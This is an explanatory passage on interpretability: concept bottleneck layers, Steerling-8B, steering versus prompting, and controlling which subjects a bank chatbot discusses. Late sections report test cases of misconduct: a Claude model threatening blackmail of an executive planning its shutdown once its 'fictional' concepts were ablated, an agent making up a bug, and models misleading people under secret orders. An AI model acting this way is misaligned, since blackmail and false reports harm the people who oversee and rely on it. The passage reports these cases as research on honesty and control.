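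The largest models these teams trained have about 8 billion parameters. Some designs match or slightly outperform ordinary models of the same size on particular tasks, but none has shown a large general advantage. Barrault and colleagues acknowledge that the LCM performs far below leading language models, and expect that catching up would require more than 70 billion parameters and a better space of sentence vectors.

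## Adding a layer of named concepts to a language model

A concept bottleneck is a layer that makes a model compute its output from a list of concepts. Unlike ConceptLM's codes, these concepts have names, so in principle a person can read which ones the model is using and switch one off. Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 for classifiers, which choose a label instead of writing text. One part of the system predicts the concepts, and another predicts the label from the concepts alone.

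This design is harder to apply to language models because almost anything can affect the next word. A list of topics such as rivers and money doesn't help a model choose between "is" and "are". Developers have to decide what to do with everything the list leaves out, and their choice largely determines how much control the named concepts give.

### From a hidden state to named concepts and back

The layer often sits between the last hidden state h and the calculation of the logits. It turns h into concept strengths, then rebuilds a hidden state from them:

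kᵢ = σ(fᵢ(h))

h̄ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … + kₙKₙ

Here f is a small trained network, and σ maps each of its results to a strength kᵢ between 0 and 1. The model also learns a vector Kᵢ for each concept during training. Only the rebuilt state h̄ reaches the output. The logit of a word is the dot product of h̄ and the word's stored vector W, so it is a sum of contributions kᵢ(Kᵢ · W), one from each concept.

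The toy model introduced at the start had the hidden state (2, 1, 2) for "He went down to the bank to" and the stored lists (1, 1, 0) for "fish" and (0, 0, 1) for "pay". Suppose we add a layer with three concepts.

| Concept | Strength | Vector | Strength × vector | Adds to "fish" | Adds to "pay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.5 | (2, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Leisure | 0.5 | (2, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
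| Money | 0.8 | (0, 0, 2.5) | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 2 |

The rebuilt state is (2, 1, 2), so the logits are 3 and 2 and the probability of "fish" is 73 percent, as before. Setting the river concept to zero leaves (1, 0, 2). The logit of "fish" drops by 2, the amount the river concept had contributed, and its probability falls to 27 percent.

A real list of concepts seldom rebuilds the hidden state this well, so some designs add a leftover term, ε, which is what remains of h after subtracting the named concepts. Suppose a second model has the same hidden state and concept vectors, but its river strength is only 0.1. Its named concepts add up to (1.2, 0.2, 2), and the leftover is (0.8, 0.8, 0). The total is still (2, 1, 2), so "fish" still has a probability of 73 percent. But setting the river concept to zero now gives (1.8, 0.8, 2), which lowers "fish" only to 65 percent. The leftover points in the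 same direction as the river vector, so it carries most of the river information, which remains when the named concept is set to zero.

With a leftover term, the layer is also no longer a strict bottleneck, because the named part and the leftover always add up to h. If the model recalculated the leftover after the edit, it would get (1, 1, 0) and cancel the edit, so an engineer has to hold the leftover fixed. Setting a concept to zero then amounts to subtracting a known direction from an ordinary hidden state. The advantage over ordinary ablation is that the developers chose and named the direction before training.

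### When a strength carries more than its name

Even without a leftover term, a concept's strength can carry information that its name does not describe, which is called leakage. Suppose a classifier judges whether restaurant reviews are positive, and one of its concepts is "food". For reviews that mention food, the strength is 0.9 if the review is positive and 0.8 if it is negative. For other reviews, it is 0.2 if positive and 0.1 if negative. A person can use these numbers to see which reviews mention food, but the next part of the classifier can also use them to separate positive reviews from negative ones. Turning "food" down might then change the verdict for reasons unrelated to food.

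*CBM-Bench* (2026) describes a leakage score that compares a concept's predicted strength c with its true value c\*:

leakage = max(0, I(c; y)/H(y) − I(c\*; y)/H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the label y, and I is how much of that uncertainty the concept removes. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, H(y) is 1 bit. If they also mention food equally often, the true value of "food" removes none of that uncertainty. The predicted strength removes all of it, so the leakage is 1, the highest possible score.

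In one set of image tests, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports an average score of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck and about 0.1 for two more elaborate designs. A fourth design scored only 0.002 even though it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low score doesn't prove that a model bases its predictions on its concepts.

Leakage may be especially hard to avoid in language because of the binding problem. "The doctor treats the nurse" and "The nurse treats the doctor" contain the same concepts, but a model must continue them differently. If only the concepts' strengths reach the output, the model has to vary those strengths, perhaps by making the concept of whoever acts slightly stronger. *From Found to Designed* (Shani, 2026), a position paper on building concepts into language models, makes the broader point that a list of explicit concepts does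 not provide rules for combining them.

### Inserting concepts into an existing model

Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, add named concepts to an already trained model. Their test model is small, with six layers and 384-dimensional hidden states. It converts text into a vector for a separate classifier and does not generate text.

To get a concept's vector, they run a text that represents the concept, such as its name, through the layers before the insertion point and scale the result to length 1. The concept's strength is the dot product of this vector and the hidden state l, so nobody has to label any examples. If M is the matrix whose rows are the concept vectors, and M† is its pseudo-inverse, the layer replaces l with

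l′ = M†Ml

This is the combination of the concept vectors closest to l. With 100 concepts, the layer keeps at most 100 of the 384 dimensions and has no leftover term to preserve the rest. Bidusa and Markovitch then briefly train the later layers to imitate the original model despite the loss.

A search program chooses the concepts from Wikipedia's category system. It starts with broad categories and measures how much each one's strength varies across a sample of texts. It favours subcategories that vary more than their parent, because these better distinguish the texts. For a set of news articles, it found "Politics" and "Business culture", but also "Chess patrons" and "Kite festivals". For reviews on the website Yelp, it found "Cuisine" and "Nightlife", but also "Potato museums".

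Adding a single layer of concepts chosen for the task barely changed accuracy. On news topics, accuracy was 91.9 percent with the layer and 91.6 percent for the original model. On Yelp reviews, it was 90.8 percent for both. When the team reused the original model's classifier without retraining it, accuracy on Yelp fell to 89.5 percent with the task-specific concepts and 87.7 percent with general-purpose ones. But 100 precise numbers can preserve a great deal of information regardless of which concepts they are named after. None of the eight versions used randomly chosen directions, so the accuracy figures do not show that the choice of concepts mattered.

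To test an edit, Bidusa and Markovitch turned down "Economy" so that high prices would not count against a restaurant or attraction. They show three negative reviews that the classifier then judged positive, including a complaint about paying $11 for a cocktail of six shrimp. They do not say how many other classifications changed, so the edit may have affected more than prices.

Changing the strength of "Economy" may also have missed some of the information about prices, because the pseudo-inverse leaves the strengths of all other concepts, including "Trade", unchanged as long as no concept vector is a combination of the others. Near-duplicates cause a different problem. The news list contains both "Sports by year" and "Sport by year", whose vectors are presumably almost parallel. Changing one strength while holding the other fixed requires moving the model's state a long way in the direction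 in which the two vectors differ, which could produce a state unlike any the model normally has.

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), presented at ICLR in 2025, extends concept bottlenecks to models that write text. Its method labels the training texts without querying GPT-4, which makes it practical for datasets of more than 500,000 examples. ChatGPT generates a list of concepts for each dataset, which for news articles includes world, sport, business and technology news. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues consider such lists far too narrow for a model that has to write about any subject.

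### Training a model with its concepts from the start

Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which offers its 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, through a commercial product. The figures for Steerling-8B are the company's own unless another source is named. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in blocks of 64 hidden tokens instead of adding one token at a time. Its concept layer would also work in an ordinary language model.

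To get a broad enough list of concepts, the team split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had another language model, from the company Mistral, write about 500 million tags for them. A clustering program grouped tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog". The team discarded incoherent groups, had the Mistral model name the rest and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. The team then trained a smaller model to label all 11 billion passages of the training text.

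Nine people judged whether the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts formed a recognisable concept. They said yes in 55 percent of responses and called the words incoherent or noisy in 17 percent. For 34 concepts, people then rated how well different names fitted the words. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for the names of similar concepts. The machine-written names therefore seem to fit the labelled text, but this does not test whether the strengths inside Steerling-8B follow the same concepts.

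The labels apply to whole passages, but the model calculates strengths for every token. Training therefore uses the probability that the concept appears at least once in a passage of T tokens:

k(passage) = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂) … (1 − k_T)

If the strengths at three tokens are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64. Training raises this number when the passage has the label and lowers it otherwise.

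To limit leakage, the team at first passed the correct labels to the output in place of the model's predicted strengths, so the word-prediction penalty could not push the strengths to carry extra information. They gradually phased this out because a model in use has no labels.

### Concepts nobody listed

Steerling-8B also has about three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones. It learns them by being trained to reconstruct whatever is left of the hidden state after the named concepts are subtracted. The unnamed concepts can therefore represent grammar and any ideas missing from the list of named ones. But someone still has to examine the trained model to find out what an unnamed concept represents, and named concepts were supposed to make that work unnecessary.

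*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), an earlier Guide Labs post, described a design in which named and unnamed concepts together replaced the hidden state. The company added a leftover term to the final model. In smaller models, leaving this term out lowered accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning from about 36 percent to 31 percent, where guessing gives 25 percent. Guide Labs randomly blanked part of the term during training so that the model would rely on it less.

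Madsen and colleagues report that concepts, named and unnamed together, account for 88 percent of the total size of the contributions to Steerling-8B's logits. The figure would be the same if the named concepts contributed 1 unit, the unnamed ones 7.8 and the leftover 1.2, so we can infer little from it about how much the model relies on concepts a person can read. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024), which describes models of protein sequences with over 700 named concepts, warns that a model can come to rely on its unnamed part and ignore the named concepts.

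Guide Labs tries to prevent this overlap by penalising any covariance between the named and unnamed parts. But zero covariance rules out only linear relationships. For example, if a named signal is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and an unnamed signal is its square, their covariance is zero, yet you can tell from the unnamed signal whether the named one is active. Even the linear overlap grew when the team trained the model to follow instructions, with the penalty rising from 1.55 to 2.86.

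A longer list would leave out fewer concepts, but someone would still have to decide where one concept ends and the next begins. Shani argues that concepts taken from people are easier to interpret, while those taken from the model may capture patterns that people have no words for. If developers fix the list too early, the model may also merge concepts it would otherwise have learned to distinguish. Steerling-8B's list came from tags in its training text, and 38 percent of it falls under science, so its named concepts are much finer in some subjects than in others.

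### The cost in performance

Ismail and colleagues describe the concept layer as a "fixed tax". They trained pairs of models with and without it, and the two models in each pair stayed close in accuracy as size increased. Later comparisons by Madsen and colleagues also suggest that the layer reduces performance only slightly, but they are hard to extrapolate because the layer's share of the parameters changes so much with size. It makes up about 89 percent of the parameters in a model whose main network has 10 million, and only 4 percent in Steerling-8B. This puts the smallest models with concepts at a disadvantage, which makes the improvement with size look steeper than it probably is.

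On seven standard tests, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent before instruction training. Llama 2 7B averaged 48.2 percent, Llama 3 8B 60.0 percent and OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, 67.3 percent. After instruction training, Steerling-8B trailed Llama 3 by more, scoring 33.6 percent to Llama 3's 55.4 percent on a different set of six tests. Guide Labs points out that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. They also differ in training data and design, so these comparisons do not isolate the concept layer's effect on the scores.

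### Changing a concept by hand

To make Steerling-8B write about a concept, Guide Labs adds the concept's vector to the hidden states in several layers before the concept layer, much as researchers steer ordinary models. It does not simply raise the concept's strength in the concept layer. A language model scored the results for 72 randomly chosen concepts.

| Version and method | Presence of the concept (0 to 2) | Quality of the text (0 to 2) |
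|---|---|---|
| First version, no change | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| First version, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| First version, concept vector added | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| After further training, concept vector added | 1.25 | 1.06 |

In the first version, adding the vector brought out the concept slightly more than a prompt did, but the text was much worse. For about a third of the concepts, the layer never registered the concept, however strongly the team added its vector. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of such changes in the model's training. They then trained it further in short phases, adding concept vectors and rewarding the model for registering the concept and using related words. This improved the scores for both concept expression and text quality.

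Suppressing a concept caused another problem. Subtracting a concept's vector lowers the logits of words that point in the same direction, but it raises those of words that point the opposite way. When the team suppressed academic and commercial publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They therefore changed the last step so that it only lowers logits:

new logit = old logit − s × max(0, e · W)

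Here e is the concept's vector scaled to length 1, and s sets the strength of the suppression. This step works partly like a word filter. If "paper" points in the direction of publishing, the model becomes less likely to write that word even in a sentence about wrapping a present.

An outside test of Steerling-8B had worse results. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked the model to spot medical emergencies and other hazards in short descriptions of patients. It caught 47 of the 132 hazards a physician wrote for the study and missed 85. For each case, the team changed the strengths of the 20 concepts most closely associated with that kind of hazard. Oddly, setting them to zero worked best, but while this corrected 17 of the 85 misses, it also made 25 of the 47 correct answers wrong. Setting random concepts to zero corrected 26 misses and made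 29 correct answers wrong.

Basu and colleagues conclude that the concepts contribute almost nothing to the model's output, partly because 99.92 percent of the concept strengths were below 0.01. That figure is weak evidence, because a short text involves few of the 33,732 concepts, and the remaining 0.08 percent is still about 27 concepts. The comparison with random concepts is better evidence that the edits did not work as intended.

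The task was also a poor test of the method, because the model could barely do it. Across all 400 cases, it flagged 35 percent of the hazards and 30 percent of the harmless cases. If a model flagged 36 percent of the physician's hazards at random, a second run would correct about 30 of its 85 misses and miss about 30 of the 47 hazards it had caught. The results with random concepts were close to these numbers. Editing a concept can correct a model's judgement only if the model makes that judgement in the first place, so a fairer test would use a task that Steerling-8B can already do reliably.

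## Controlling what a system talks about

A company that runs a chatbot usually wants it to avoid certain subjects. A bank, for example, may not want its assistant to give medical advice. The company can write the rule into the chatbot's instructions or check messages with a filter. With a concept-level component, an engineer could also find the subject inside the model and weaken its influence, however a customer words a question. Basu and colleagues' edits to Steerling-8B worked no better than random ones, which shows that naming a concept doesn't guarantee this kind of control.

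### Not mentioning, not using and not knowing

A rule restricting a subject can mean at least three things. A bank might want its assistant not to mention customers' health, not to use it when reasoning about a loan, or not to know anything about medicine.

A system can reason about a subject without mentioning it. Claude worked out how many legs a spider has without writing the word "spider". A bank's assistant could similarly infer from pharmacy payments that a customer is ill and recommend a smaller loan, and checking its messages for medical terms would not reveal this. The assistant could also repeat a customer's word "chemotherapy" without letting it affect how it calculates her repayments.

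Ignorance is the hardest of the three to establish, because a model that can't answer a question may still have the relevant knowledge. Calderon and colleagues found that models often failed to recall a fact in reverse but could pick it out in a multiple-choice test. Ignorance can also defeat the purpose of the rule, since an assistant with no medical knowledge would have trouble recognising the medical questions it should decline.

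### What each method changes

| Method | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The text the model reads | Everything the model has learned |
| Separate filter | Which messages get through | The model's reasoning and knowledge |
| Steering or ablation | Hidden states while the model runs | The model's parameters, and often other forms of the same concept |
| Removal by training | The model's parameters | Possibly some knowledge that tests fail to detect |

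An output filter can block mentions of a subject, but it can't detect whether the model used that subject to reach its answer. An input filter can keep a message from reaching the model, which leaves the customer without an answer.

Instructions can affect reasoning, but they seem to work mainly on the active concepts. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, "Python" rose sharply in the J-lens's list of words, but a probe for Python code that ignored the J-space hardly changed. The same probe responded strongly to real Python code. Tests of three other properties, including verb tense, gave similar results. An instruction to disregard a customer's illness might therefore change what the model does with the information without changing how it represents her message.

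Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to try to remove knowledge, which *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes as the negative side of steering. An edit made only while the model runs leaves the knowledge in the parameters. Removal by training aims to change the parameters themselves, but testing whether it worked requires more than direct questions.

### Golden Gate Claude

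The best-known demonstration of steering dates from May 2024. For 24 hours, the public could talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers had turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge (Anthropic, *Golden Gate Claude*, 2024). The software developer Simon Willison asked it to name a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", with the explanation that the name would suit the bird's orange colour (Willison, *Golden Gate Claude*, 2024).

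The demonstration showed that a single feature can change the subject of a conversation while the model still writes coherent sentences. The control was crude, since the bridge came up whether or not it was relevant. The demonstration is also weak evidence that engineers could keep a model off a subject. Turning up one feature is enough to introduce the bridge, but to exclude it they would have to suppress every feature that can lead the model to it.

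### Steering compared with prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with simpler ways to bring a subject into a model's answers. They tested two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using 500 concepts per layer. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for how well it followed the user's instruction, and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

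score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5 overall. An answer that gets a zero on any of the three ratings scores zero overall, so a fluent essay about a bridge scores zero if the user asked for a soup recipe.

The team also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

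| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for the concept | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average hidden states with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
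| Word counts | Not tested | 0.914 |

Prompting was the best way to introduce a concept, and its lead over steering grew with model size. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.07 on the larger one, while steering with the difference between averages stayed at 0.24. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for steering towards it. So even if a direction reliably detects medical text, changing it may not control what the model writes.

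Stronger steering also made the models follow instructions less well, whichever steering method was used. In a study of 17 models, Wu, Zhao and Chen found that the effect on the target concept rises with steering strength, peaks, and then falls as the output degrades. They also found that models are easier to steer towards objects, people and cities than towards abstract concepts, so a category such as medical advice would probably be harder to target. The first version of Steerling-8B also wrote better text when a prompt described the concept than when Guide Labs added the concept's vector.

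Prompts that introduce a concept can have side effects too. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports that models often did not follow the required answer format, whether steered with a prompt or a vector. On arithmetic problems, a model steered towards a programming concept sometimes wrote Python code that would calculate the right answer instead of giving the answer.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underrates sparse autoencoders because many of its features had poor labels. They relabelled features by checking which ones were active on posts that Stack Exchange users had tagged with a subject, such as "baseball". With labels from several of the forums, features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompts. But they kept only the 50 best matches between features and labels in each test, so the results show that some features steer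 well, not that there is a good feature for every subject a company might want to control. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful in research than in a finished product.

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) describes a test of keeping a concept out of a model's output when the request invites the model to write about it. The researchers either subtracted a steering vector for the concept or put an instruction to avoid it before the request. Subtracting the vector worked without further training, but the instruction was again the best method overall. This is not very surprising, since developers train these models to follow instructions but not to work with altered hidden states.

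### What "ignore" does inside a model

An instruction to avoid a subject has to name it, which brings it to the model's attention. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the J-lens listed "orange". They then repeated the task with other instructions and recorded how often the concept reached the top of the list.

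The concept almost never appeared when the prompt didn't mention it. Merely mentioning it put it at the top on most trials, and telling the model not to think about it barely lowered that rate. Calling the concept irrelevant to the task lowered the rate much more, though it still appeared more often than when it wasn't mentioned. These results come from tasks that involved thinking of an object or doing a sum. The pattern was less clear in a third task, counting the characters in a line.

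In a further test with 40 concepts, Claude obeyed a rule against mentioning a concept but broke a rule against thinking about it. It copied the sentence perfectly every time, but the concept was nearly always among its top five J-lens words at some point. The J-lens also listed words beginning with "fail" on 93 percent of these trials and "damn" on 82 percent, compared with 17 and 30 percent before post-training. Neither appeared when Claude was told to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that Claude was registering its own failure, but acknowledge that the words could be a response to the instruction itself.

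Other models behave similarly. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a suppressed concept is harder to recover from hidden states than one the prompt simply mentions, but much easier to recover than one that is absent. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) found that a forbidden concept rebounds right after the instruction, and more strongly when the text that follows is long or related in meaning. The same rebound may occur when a bank's assistant has a long conversation about health insurance.

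A company might therefore do better to tell its assistant that a subject is irrelevant than to forbid the subject. But the experiments on Claude don't show that one wording would prevent more mistakes than the other in a real conversation, because they measured activity inside the model, and Claude never wrote the forbidden word with either wording.

### Avoiding a subject requires representing it

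Some of this activity may allow a model to obey an instruction to avoid a topic. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated "France" in the earlier middle layers, Claude could still name the country a sentence implied but became much worse at avoiding mention of it.

Ablation in later layers, from 75 to 92 percent of the way through the model, instead made Claude less likely to say "France" whether it was supposed to name the country or avoid it. The same pattern held on average across 63 descriptions that each implied a concept.

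A company that told its assistant to avoid medicine and also ablated the medical concept in these earlier layers might therefore make the assistant talk about medicine more. Ablating the concept in the late layers is a safer way to prevent mentions, but by then the model has had most of its layers to reason with it. Stopping the model from using the concept would require an earlier edit, and even that may not prevent every use. For example, Claude continued a passage in Spanish after the team had swapped "Spanish" for "French".

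Removing a concept can also disrupt good behaviour that depends on it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did, but when researchers ablated concepts such as "fake" and "fictional", whose presence showed that Claude had recognised the scenario as staged, it sometimes threatened blackmail.

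### Training a model on what it would say if asked

Instead of removing a concept, developers can try to make a useful one active. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model thinks with concepts it is disposed to put into words, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there. They called their method counterfactual reflection training and tried it on Claude Haiku 4.5:

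1. They started the model on 10,000 tasks and stopped each one at a random point.
2. They added a question asking the model to reflect, such as what the most honest thing to do would be.
3. The model wrote an answer with the help of 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave.
4. They deleted the principles and trained the model to produce only the answer.

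The model then took two tests in which nobody asked it to reflect. In one, it had to summarise the progress of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had made one up. In the other, it played a professional with secret orders to mislead people. Graders scored dishonesty from 0 to 1.

| Test | Original model | After training | Original, concepts ablated | After training, concepts ablated |
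|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up bug (27 cases) | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Secret orders (100 cases) | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The training made words such as "ethical" and "honestly" more prominent in the J-lens before the model answered. Ablating these words and related ones undid most of the improvement on the made-up bugs. On the secret orders, the same ablation made both models more dishonest, and about three quarters of the gap between the two models remained. The active concepts seem to explain nearly all of the improvement on the made-up bugs but much less on the secret orders.

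These tests were about honesty, but a bank could try the same method to control which subjects its assistant discusses. It could train the assistant to explain, if interrupted, that it may help customers pay for treatment but should leave the choice of treatment to a doctor. The bank would not need examples of the assistant handling such questions correctly for the training, but it would need them to check that the method had worked.

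### A question about paying for chemotherapy

Suppose a bank bars its assistant from giving medical advice. A customer writes that she starts chemotherapy next month and won't be able to work. She asks whether she can pause her mortgage payments and whether she will lose interest if she withdraws savings to pay the hospital.

A rule that blocks the word "chemotherapy" would turn her away, and so would one that blocks the concept of medicine, because her message is about an illness. The bank needs to block a narrower concept, requests for medical advice. Whether a message is such a request depends on how its parts fit together. "Should I use my savings to pay for chemotherapy?" and "Should I skip chemotherapy to protect my savings?" involve much the same concepts, but only the second asks for a medical decision. A one-sentence instruction can draw this distinction, but a list of active concepts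 may not, for the same reason that Dawlah and colleagues could hardly tell from the J-space who was treating whom.

Ablating the medical concept would also make the answer worse. To help this customer, the assistant has to consider that her income will fall and that she may qualify for a hardship scheme. With the concept suppressed, it might give a generic answer about mortgages, or suggest a payment pause that is too short, without accounting for the fact that chemotherapy can last for months.

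The invented counts below compare two filters on 1,000 messages to the bank. The word rule blocks any message that contains a listed medical term. The concept rule blocks a message when a probe detects a request for medical advice.

| Type of message | Number | Blocked by word rule | Blocked by concept rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for medical advice, using a listed word | 25 | 25 | 23 |
| Asks for medical advice in everyday words ("My chest hurts on the stairs. Should I worry?") | 15 | 0 | 12 |
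| Asks about banking and mentions treatment | 60 | 60 | 15 |
| Asks about banking only | 900 | 10 | 4 |

The word rule catches 25 of the 40 requests for medical advice and wrongly blocks 70 banking questions, including some about a "health check" for a pension. The concept rule catches 35 and wrongly blocks 19. The word rule's mistakes are easier to predict and fix, because anyone can read the list and delete "health". It is harder to say why the probe blocked 15 of the customers who mentioned treatment. It may have responded to how worried they sounded, which would be a form of leakage.

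In practice, the advantage of a concept rule may be smaller. In AxBench, a classifier based on word counts scored 0.914 for detection, not far below the 0.940 of a linear probe, even though some of the test passages used a related word in a different sense. That classifier was more flexible than a list of banned terms because it learned how much weight to give each word. It could also use patterns in the test passages that came from the language models that wrote them. Still, a company that wants to recognise a clear-cut subject should probably try a simple text classifier before it looks inside the model.

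### Contested categories

People mostly agree on whether a message asks for medical advice, but much less on what counts as hate speech. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (September 2026), Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee examined whether language models represent contested categories like hate speech as clearly as ordinary subjects. They took 100 sentences of each kind, averaged the last layer's hidden states over each sentence, and divided the typical distance between the two kinds by the typical distance within each kind, so a ratio of 1 means no separation.

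| Comparison | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 |
| Hateful and other tweets | 1.012 | 1.012 |

The two groups of tweets could still have differed in how their hidden states were spread out. The team found marginal evidence of this in GPT-OSS-20B and none in BERT. Asking the models whether each tweet was hate speech did not help.

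The comparison is uneven because all the tweets were about the 2020 US presidential election, while the other pairs differed in subject. Ponde and colleagues chose a single source so that differences in style or topic wouldn't be mistaken for a difference in hatefulness. But as a result, the low ratio may show only that averaged hidden states mostly reflect the subject. A useful control would split the same tweets by a clear distinction, such as which candidate the writer supports.

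A single direction can also separate two groups when the ratio is near 1. Suppose the groups differ in only one of the 2,880 numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's representations, by four standard deviations, and the other numbers vary independently by the same amount in both. A probe that reads that one number would be right about 98 percent of the time, yet the ratio of distances would be only about 1.001. Ponde and colleagues accept that poor separation doesn't make classification impossible, but they treat it as a warning that a classifier may have to learn a boundary that the model's representations don't already contain.

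Somebody has to decide which messages count as hateful. Many people would call one tweet in the hateful group, "Worship of dictator trump", an ordinary political insult. A probe trained on such labels would reproduce the judgement of whoever assigned them. If several people label each message and the company keeps only the majority's answer, the probe also can't reflect how many disagreed. The probe is a direction in a space of 2,880 numbers, so people can't dispute it as they could a written rule unless the company publishes the examples behind it.

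The company must also decide how sure the filter has to be. If p is the probability that a message breaks the rule, blocking it makes sense when

p × cost of letting it through > (1 − p) × cost of blocking it wrongly

If letting a forbidden message through is four times as bad as blocking a permitted one, the filter should block whenever p is above 0.2. Many of the messages it blocks may then be permitted ones, often from the people with most reason to raise the subject, such as cancer patients or people describing abuse they have received. The bank can make a wrong block less harmful by passing doubtful messages to a member of staff.

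For hate speech, p may not measure uncertainty about a fact. If six out of ten people call a tweet hateful, more evidence about the tweet may not resolve the disagreement, and the choice of threshold decides whose view prevails.
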